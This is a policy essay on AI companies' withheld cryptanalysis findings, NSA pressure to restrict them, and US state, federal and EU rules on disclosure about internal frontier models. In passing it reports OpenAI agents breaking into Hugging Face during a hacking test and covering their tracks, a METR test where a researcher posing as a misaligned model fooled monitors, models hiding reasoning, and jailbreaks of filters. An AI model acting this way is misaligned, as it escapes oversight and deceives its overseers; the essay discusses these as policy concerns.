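In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing attacks on cryptography. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes two from Claude Mythos. One was against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other improved on earlier attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

The companies also had findings they didn't publish. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that they had been talking privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

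*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reports that all three companies paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The public heard nothing official until December 2, when the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods rely on mathematical problems that should be hard to solve even with quantum computers.

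The notice (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*) said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some encryption in use. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) noted that the agency didn't specify which systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and was more specific. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key encryption.

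On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

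Meanwhile, the NSA was considering rules that would go much further. Geo News reports that these might require clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, limit ordinary users' ability to find weaknesses with AI, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether the agency meant them as formal requirements or who would enforce them. Reuters also said the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

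### The lattice papers

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum methods. The main paper gave a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first shared the findings privately in November. The joint statement says the findings are unrelated to the weaknesses the two companies are keeping secret.

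Ben-Sasson (2026) explained in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that the lattice result concerned a new generation of mathematical puzzles, not the ones that protect most current traffic. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the result didn't break the new US standards but expected the attack to improve. NIST, the agency responsible for those standards, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them.

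Anyone with the training can check these judgements against the papers, but outsiders have to take the word of the companies and the government about the secret findings, and both have reasons to avoid panic. Knodel complains that about ten days of rumours had made it seem as if the sky was falling. This was partly because few people could tell a weaker mathematical assumption from a broken encryption system, a difference that experts can at least explain when the papers are published.

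The comparison doesn't show that Anthropic should have published everything. The lattice papers described a theoretical attack that needs a quantum computer, whereas the secret findings concern encryption that billions of people use. Notifying specialists privately before publishing makes sense when defenders can be ready in weeks, but replacing most of the internet's encryption will take much longer.

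### Applying the rules to the secret findings

The table's example is a codebreaking method that a company's own model found and that the company has reported to the NSA but not published.

| Legal tool | What brings it into force | Effect on the method |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Government ownership, production or control | Covers the NSA's own analysis, but probably not the company's copy |
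| Atomic Energy Act | Information about nuclear weapons or materials | None |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application | None, unless the company applies for a patent |
| Export controls | Transfer abroad or to a foreign national | Could keep foreign staff away from it, but a ban on publishing would be open to challenge |
| Contracts and clearances | A signed agreement | Binds the companies and employees that sign |
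| Court injunction | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Possible, but uncertain without a statute |

Export controls are probably the government's strongest existing power. The companies may have given up the exemption for fundamental research by accepting national security restrictions when they paused and withheld their results at the NSA's request. The Commerce Department could then require licences before foreign employees worked on the method. If a company published the method anyway, the Commerce Department would face much the same objection that Justice Department lawyers raised in 1978.

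The government would also have trouble getting an injunction because of its own public statements. On December 2 the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", and a company's lawyers would quote this. The government could reply that only the secrecy of the method keeps the weaknesses from being an immediate threat, and that publishing it would make them one. This is reasonable, but a judge would need to see the method to assess the argument.

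So far the government seems to have relied on requests, which are lawful if a company is free to refuse. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), however, the Supreme Court struck down a system in which a state commission "advised" distributors to stop selling certain books and hinted at prosecution. An AI company that had recently seen the government restrict a rival's model might doubt that it was free to refuse. But it would have to sue to challenge the request, and companies that want government contracts and quick approval of their models have good reasons not to.

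Clearances would be easiest to impose as a condition of cooperation. The NSA could offer to share what it knows about a weakness with employees who have clearances and signed nondisclosure agreements. After seeing classified information, those employees would find it hard to publish related work of their own without a dispute over where the ideas came from. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might even be barred from seeing their own work after the government classified it.

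### The case for keeping the method secret

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than a general wish to slow competitors, because a spy agency could immediately use a codebreaking method on messages it already has. Geo News reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks the government is right to decide who sees such research, since the government has an unusually strong interest in encryption.

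Classifying a result doesn't secure the computers that store it. The companies could guard the method to a government standard without forbidding anyone to discuss its existence. A clearance requirement would screen out some untrustworthy employees but do little to stop hackers.

Secrecy also gives defenders time to repair their systems. A fix for an ordinary software flaw often reveals the flaw to attackers, but the fix for these encryption weaknesses is to adopt post-quantum standards that are already public. Although there is a good case for keeping the attack method secret, the case for withholding the warning is weak because the government can tell everyone what to do without revealing how the attack works.

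The delay before the warning could do lasting harm because, according to the NSA's notice, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An organisation that needs seven months to change its encryption and starts on December 2 will finish at the beginning of July. Starting on September 1 would have better protected three months of its messages. Officials may have needed some of the autumn to check the findings and prepare advice, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

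It is hard to say how long the method will stay secret. Downloadable models seem to trail Anthropic's best internal ones by roughly five to seven and a half months. If the companies made their discoveries in August, downloadable models of similar general ability would appear between January and March 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI are due to finish moving their own systems. The August date is an assumption, and a model of similar ability might not find the same weaknesses without a lot of computing power and expert help. But other researchers now know from the announcement that there is something to find, and Prince has given them a good idea of where to look.

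### The case against wider restrictions

Cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues for more of this testing. The joint statement cites her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds that restricting research into weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

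The NSA employs many excellent mathematicians who could check a classified result, but they couldn't replace the worldwide group of researchers who test public standards. If wider restrictions had required Anthropic to get permission to publish the lattice papers, people deciding whether to adopt lattice-based encryption might not have learned about a possible problem with it.

Classification could also keep out people who check AI systems for other dangers. An evaluator without a clearance couldn't read the records of a model's codebreaking work. If the model had deceived its supervisors or escaped from its test environment during that work, the evidence might be classified along with the mathematics. Outsiders have reason to examine this kind of work, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

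The companies would also lose staff. They employ experts from around the world, and Geo News notes that they would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for Americans. A narrow rule covering a few dozen codebreaking specialists might be tolerable, but it would be harder to apply to general-purpose models, because an engineer who improves a model's mathematical reasoning may improve its codebreaking without trying to.

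Foreign companies could continue the research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and compared this with estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead, or less than a third if the lead is the six to seven months that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in cybersecurity. Both calculations assume that Chinese researchers were making progress on the same problem, which outsiders don't know.

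The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so if it saw every important weakness first, it could exploit some of them before telling anyone. The December warning is evidence that it doesn't always do this, but outsiders can't tell how many warnings it has withheld.

VandeHei likens the agency's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", yet he thinks officials handled the encryption problem well. Both judgements could be right. The NSA's technical skills, which no other federal agency can match, make it a good judge of whether a weakness is real, but they don't make it neutral about when the public should know. Under a voluntary arrangement, no court or outside body has to review its decision. In August the NSA's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’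 AI models, top official says*.

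## What laws and official agreements require companies to disclose

Several rules push AI companies to disclose more, even as the NSA considers limiting what they can publish. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union regulates them through its AI Act. The US federal government relies on two voluntary arrangements: Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

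The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer of such a model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

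| Rules | Who discloses | What, and to whom | When | What companies can withhold | Maximum penalty | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Safety framework and release reports to the public; summaries of internal risk and incident reports to the state | Release report by launch; summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Trade secrets and details that threaten security or public safety | $1 million per violation | Summaries and incident reports, but no release report |
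| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus an ownership statement to the state | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus an annual audit report to the public and the state | Incidents within 72 hours; audits from 2028 | Sensitive parts of the audit report, among other things | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California |
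| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market | Model reports and serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Report by launch; incidents within days | Sensitive details in public summaries | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly exempt until launch |
| Executive Order 14409 | Companies that volunteer | Access for federal agencies to models with strong hacking skills | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access | Whatever they choose | None | Unclear |
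| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Evidence about safety controls to an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Everything, as far as the public is concerned | None | Monitoring starts during training |

### California's public reports and private summaries

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using models internally. Developers must then follow their own frameworks, which makes previously voluntary promises legally binding. This also gives companies that want to limit their legal risk a reason to keep the promises vague.

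A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the day it releases a new model. It can include this information in a system card. A large developer that published its safety results weeks after launch, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break the law if the model was above the size threshold.

The law counts a model as deployed once the company lets outsiders use it, even just a few selected partners. Giving it to an evaluator for testing doesn't count as deployment. A company can therefore use a model internally for as long as it likes without publishing a report on it.

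California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what a company should disclose about internal use. A company could give test scores and describe how much freedom its models have, or simply write that it assessed the risk and found it low.

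Only officials with a specific need to know can read these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The law expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it gives no such permission for the summaries of internal risk. The regular reports most relevant to secret development may therefore stay within a state disaster agency.

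Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. Anthropic already did something similar when it explained the cuts to its risk assessment of Mythos Preview. Under this rule, the state can check later whether a redaction was justified, but readers don't find out at the time.

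### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign spy could steal a frontier model without the developer having to report it to California. The EU's Code covers theft of weights even if nobody is hurt.

A model deceiving its own developer can also count, if it does so to get around controls and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to classify under this definition because it caused no known injuries and began in a test of hacking rather than deception. Whether OpenAI had to report it would depend largely on how much the agents' attempts to cover their tracks raised the risk of catastrophe, and the company would be the first to judge that.

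The ban on misleading statements has similar limits, and works better against lies than against statements that are true but unhelpful. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but allows statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For example, California's attorney general would probably struggle to win a case over Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" statement, because it matched the company's central estimate.

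The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. It is a much smaller share for the leading developers, so the publicity would probably hurt them more than the fine.

### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

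Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, excluding any who are accused. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

SB 53's new protections don't cover engineers who build models but have no safety role, so they have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, even if other channels fail, which is less than "A Right to Warn" called for. It doesn't protect an employee who thinks the public should know about a startling new capability but can't point to a catastrophic danger or a broken rule.

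### New York and Illinois

New York originally planned fines under its RAISE Act of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and brought most of the law into line with California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

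New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them, and can be fined $1,000 a day if they operate a frontier model there without filing. Unlike California's law, New York's has no whistleblower protection, but it creates an office that can write new rules on reporting and publication. That power could be the most useful part of the law, because the office could specify what a summary of internal risk must contain without new legislation.

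Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). Lawmakers estimated that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so large developers can hardly avoid all three.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the terms. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes or making copies. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

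The state also receives a redacted copy, so officials will depend on the auditor much as the public depends on METR. The audit checks whether the company has complied with the Act, not whether its models are safe, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak framework.

Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors at first. Accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. Gyges raised the second problem about METR. The audits don't begin until 2028, which gives both groups some time to prepare but leaves today's models unaudited under this law.

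### The European Union's preference for regulators

California makes companies publish their risk assessments for new models, whereas the EU has them report directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice. The Code asks for a model report that describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models.

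The European requirement goes further than California's release report, because a company that launches a model in Europe must explain what it did with the model beforehand. But the explanation may come months after internal use began, and a company that never puts the model on the European market may never have to give one.

European fines can be much larger than American ones. A company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation in California.

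### What officials have done with confidential information

Outsiders can't judge the quality of the summaries of internal risk that companies send to California. The state's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Both reports will be anonymised, and neither has to cover these summaries.

The published documents are easier to assess. The December 2025 transparency index, in which few companies showed how well their safeguards worked, is a useful baseline because SB 53 took effect the following month. If companies score no better in the next index on items the law covers, they are probably meeting their duties with general statements.

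When companies report confidentially to a state, the information doesn't necessarily reach anyone else. In September 2026, more than eight months after California's SB 53 took effect, Representative Casar asked Anthropic directly about incidents with its internal models, evidently because he couldn't get the answer from the state's system.

There is better evidence about voluntary arrangements with technical agencies. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI let the British and American testing centres, AISI and CAISI, try unreleased versions of the filters that block harmful requests. The testers found several ways around the filters, including encoded requests and "universal jailbreaks", which work on many kinds of harmful request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Confidential disclosure clearly succeeded here, because publishing the weaknesses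 before the companies fixed them would have helped attackers.

Officials have also used private information to warn the public, as the NSA did about encryption in December, and to order Fable 5 withdrawn from foreign users. A company that expects such an order may be less willing to volunteer information. This is a reason to make some disclosures compulsory, since otherwise the most open companies face the greatest risk of being restricted.

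### Federal review before release

In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Executive Order 14409 followed on June 2. Its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and design a framework for companies to voluntarily submit models for review.

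If a model does well enough on the tests, the director of the NSA can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

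The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen but wasn't good at finding software flaws wouldn't qualify. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, which at least addresses the backlog that followed Mythos Preview.

The order explicitly says that it doesn't authorise a compulsory licensing system for AI models. Yet ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Companies deciding whether to volunteer have to consider the order's terms and also that the government has shown it can force them to withdraw models without it.

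### The dispute over the secret framework

Officials finished the White House AI framework by August 1. The framework wasn't classified, but the White House wouldn't release it. The tests and the thresholds for designating a model were classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains that the White House had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else works without knowing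 what the framework says.

A Semafor columnist argued that the framework was meant to give the government a head start on new hacking capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Critics had pointed out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines and cars. The columnist acknowledged the comparison but thought it was a mistake to see the framework as a safety certificate, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

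The case for keeping the test questions secret is strong, because developers can train models to do well on public ones. A detailed hacking test might also show attackers which systems the government worries about. The case for keeping the thresholds secret is less clear. Publishing them would help a small company know when it needs to contact the NSA, but a developer could also use them to keep a model's measured performance just below the threshold.

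These reasons don't justify hiding the procedure. Without helping anyone cheat on the tests, the White House could explain who tests a model, how officials protect it from theft, whether they can keep using it after the 30 days, and how a company can challenge a designation.

The harm to smaller companies may be modest for now. Semafor cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the most advanced American models and exempt cheaper ones. But companies close to that level still need to plan, and early access to powerful models is valuable. If officials help choose who gets early access under rules that only the largest developers have read, other companies can't tell whether they were treated fairly.

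Outsiders also can't tell whether the tests work. A classified test might be so easy that officials would designate almost every model, or it might miss the skills that matter. Independent experts with security clearances could check it without publishing the questions, but the public would then have to trust those experts too.

### If a company never releases the model

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supports the order but thinks it has a large gap. The institute's *Under the Radar* argues that the most capable models are ones that only a company's own staff can use. The 30-day access period is tied to a planned release to trusted partners, so it never begins if the company plans no release.

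The institute makes the same criticism of the June export controls. The controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so a foreign employee who lost access to those models could still have used a stronger successor. The institute cites reports that one such successor finished training later that month. If a foreign government stole a model like that, it could have better hacking tools than the American agencies that defend against such attacks.

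The institute estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. METR's data suggest the gap at Anthropic was 2.3 to 4.3 months in the autumn.

The order partly addresses this by letting companies ask whether a model "under development" would count as covered. The institute suggests that agencies interpret this to include access to internal models as soon as they match or beat a company's best. Companies have also volunteered information about unreleased models, including the encryption findings, but a less cooperative company could say nothing.

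The institute's strongest example is Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company has never released a model, and the institute says the government has no visibility into it. State law may not change that much, because a company that sells nothing is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. Below that threshold, it wouldn't count as a large developer or have to send California summaries of internal risk. The threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it could also exempt a well-funded company that develops powerful AI entirely in secret.

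### The White House Accord

Trump and six AI companies signed the Accord on September 29, 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and tries to stop them from hacking outside systems.
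2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

Monitoring begins during training, so the Accord covers models that the company never releases, which is an advantage over most of the other rules. But the reports go to the company's own directors, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to send them to the government or publish them.

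In December the companies agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they planned to introduce the controls. That announcement is the closest thing to a public disclosure in the agreement. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

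Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. OpenAI and Anthropic already have agreements with outside evaluators, so they could probably meet the December deadline without changing much.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The Accord's text allows for its terms to become law eventually. Until then, a company could withhold a damning auditor's report from the public without legal penalty under the Accord. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish at least a redacted version of their compliance audits.

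## Proposals for wider disclosure

Under current rules, outsiders learn fairly little about models that companies use only internally. People who want to change this disagree about who should learn more. Some would tell a few officials, some would let outside experts investigate and publish their findings, and others would tell the public.

### Telling a few officials

In 2025 Stix and colleagues proposed that a company write a system card before its own staff start using a model, instead of when the model goes on sale. The card would cover the model's capabilities, test results and safety measures. Only cleared employees and relevant government agencies would read it, so rivals would learn nothing unless the card leaked. A new team and a new board inside the company would supervise internal use.

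Officials would therefore hear about a model before its developer began using it, whereas California's summaries of internal risk may reach them months later. But the proposal is addressed to companies, which could ignore it. Stix and colleagues suggest that the government offer energy supplies and better security in exchange for the information. This might tempt a company that is short of electricity, but an agency could not insist on much if it had to bargain for information.

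A regulator might not always need a new law to demand such a card. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly included internal use. But California's SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when outsiders can use it.

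In an AI Frontiers commentary, Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya proposed that the US government require companies to describe their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them from theft. They also wanted CAISI, the government's testing centre, to start its voluntary tests earlier in a model's development. They doubted that competition would produce good security without government help, because strict security slows a company down, some of the work benefits rivals who contribute nothing, and spending more only after a theft is too late.

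Companies could disclose roughly how secure their models are without helping thieves. The research organisation RAND has a five-level security scale, on which level 1 should stop amateurs and level 5 should stop the world's best attackers. Google has said that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2. Publishing a level like this gives officials a fair idea of the risk of theft without revealing the specific defences.

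Officials can also leak what they learn. According to the same commentary, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. A government that collected every developer's security plans in one office would create an excellent target for spies.

Confidential reports also leave power with a few people. *Model access for third parties* cautiously supports letting the government use the best internal models, but expresses slight worry about the government having much better access than the public.

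### Letting outsiders investigate and publish

More people would learn something if evaluators could publish their findings. In October 2026 METR set out how developers could work with it to produce evidence for the public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers three questions:

- **Alignment:** What do the company's internal incidents reveal, and could training be hiding evidence of worse problems?
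- **Control:** Could the company's internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- **Acceleration:** How much faster are the company's models improving because AI is doing some of the research?

The first question matters because a fall in observed incidents can be misleading. If a company trains a model against the bad behaviour it has noticed, incidents may fall because the model behaves better or because its misbehaviour has become harder to notice. To tell which, an evaluator would need to know how the company trained the model.

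METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a control test in which a METR researcher played a misaligned model and disabled or fooled a company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that models at the time would find it very hard to evade such monitoring, presumably because companies can read the reasoning in which models plan. This is less reassuring if, as Mills's sources said in November, some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning. To judge the result, readers need to know both that the researcher beat the monitors and that reading the notes would have exposed the plan, and a company might be tempted to publish only one of these findings.

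The company would keep its weights and methods secret, and could still redact other non-public information, as Anthropic did in METR's November assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that an earlier agreement gave Anthropic the right to veto the entire review. Anthropic redacted nothing from it, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but if a company did veto a review, the public might never hear of it.

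Developers can walk away from any of these arrangements. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a federal law under which they would have to:

- test their models for catastrophic risks and publish a summary of the results
- publish regular reports on the overall risk from their models
- have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of this work
- describe their security in general terms to the public, and in detail to a government agency if it asks

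The government could also block or deter dangerous deployments, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

The law would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The developer would also have to earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test matters for secrecy because it could cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

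Anthropic already publishes risk reports and works with evaluators, so the law would impose costs on its competitors that it has taken on by choice. That isn't a good reason to reject the idea, but legislators should look carefully at the details, including how companies would choose their evaluators, since they may prefer lenient ones. Anthropic wants governments and the industry to set standards and secure funding for evaluators. Legislators should also look at how the law defines "deployment", because the power to block deployment would do little about a model that a company keeps to itself unless the definition included internal use.

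### Telling everyone

In 2024 Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed that companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, without having to explain how they achieved it. Companies would also publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, and their reasons for thinking the models are safe. The proposal also included legal protection for whistleblowers.

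Kokotajlo went further in his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project. He first wanted chief executives to promise publicly that they wouldn't train AGI in secret. Such a promise is easy to make while AGI seems far off, and embarrassing to break later. He then suggested three commitments for companies:

1. Once a company's models reach certain scores, it posts its best internal results on a public scoreboard.
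2. At least 10,000 outside researchers can use every model that the company still uses internally, under heavy monitoring, to look for faults and study alignment.
3. The company publishes a safety case, an argument for why it isn't endangering the public, and keeps it up to date. Its employees can criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

The weights would stay secret. The commitments reinforce each other. A company might understate its models' abilities on the scoreboard by testing them half-heartedly, but thousands of researchers with access to the same models could repeat the tests. Employees could point out anything misleading in the safety case.

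The second commitment is the riskiest. Among 10,000 researchers, some would probably work for rivals or foreign governments, and might use the model's answers to train another model. Heavy monitoring should catch bulk copying, but probably not a spy who asks a few good questions. Kokotajlo concedes that bad actors would find out about some things sooner, though he thinks people exaggerate this downside. He also admits that the same small group would still make the decisions, although many more people could argue with them.

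Outside researchers could also get a worse model than the staff have. *Model access for third parties* lists several ways this can happen, in order of expected severity. The company may never release its best models, may release them late, or may add refusals that don't apply to its own employees. Kokotajlo's proposal deals with the first two. The third is harder because someone studying whether a model would help criminals needs a version that doesn't refuse, and no sensible company would give that version to 10,000 people. A few dozen vetted specialists could use it instead.

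### Releasing a model before using it for research

Brinton, who estimated how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones, proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. The public wouldn't need a report on these models' capabilities, because anyone could try them. Companies could still keep their weights and training methods secret.

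Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic could have tested Mythos Preview in 2026 during the three and a half months before Fable 5 came out, but its researchers would have had to work with an older model. The rule is broader than the AI Futures Project's suggestion, which covers only models nearly able to automate AI research.

A rule covering the models that companies use for research would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see which model an engineer is using. The rule would also have to define what counts as the same model, since a company might release a restricted version of a model, such as Fable 5, and use the unrestricted one for research. It would have to define research too, since modern training uses models to generate data and grade answers, which looks a lot like research.

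Companies might also rush to release a dangerous model because they want to use it themselves. If they judged it too dangerous to release, they would have to do without it in their research while foreign competitors carried on. Supporters can reply that a company that can't make a model safe for customers shouldn't trust it to build the next one. But customers may misuse a model that would be fairly safe in a laboratory.

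### Opening all AI research

The widest proposal comes from *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. As Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice*, the central idea is roughly that anyone could see any training code or model design that an AI researcher could see, and run any experiment that an AI researcher could run. If one country disliked what another was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

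Under *Plan A*, everyone could check everyone else, so the plan wouldn't rely on a few evaluators or officials. It would also give up the training methods that Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect. If a government later abandoned the agreement, it would keep everything it had learned, and the leading developers would have lost most of their advantage. Some formal models find close races especially dangerous. In others, rivals can stop safely if they can see each other stop, which *Plan A* is meant to make possible. Total openness therefore makes sense as part of an agreement that both countries can enforce, but it would be reckless for one company or country to adopt it alone.

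### Four kinds of information about internal models

Charnock and colleagues divide the information a company could report about an internal model into four categories. They usually recommend a general summary for the public and details for regulators or evaluators, but the risks differ between categories.

**Capabilities** include test scores, how the model differs from public ones, and how much computing power the company gives it. Disclosing which family a model belongs to could reveal a new pretraining run to competitors long before release, so Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay. For computing power, they suggest summary figures, or private reporting if even those might intensify a race.

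**Usage** covers the model's tasks, how long it works without human steering, and how much of its work people review. Detailed disclosure could show competitors where in the training process AI is most useful, but a list of general tasks gives away much less. Companies may also fear criticism if a model works with little supervision, and Charnock and colleagues admit they can't remove this risk.

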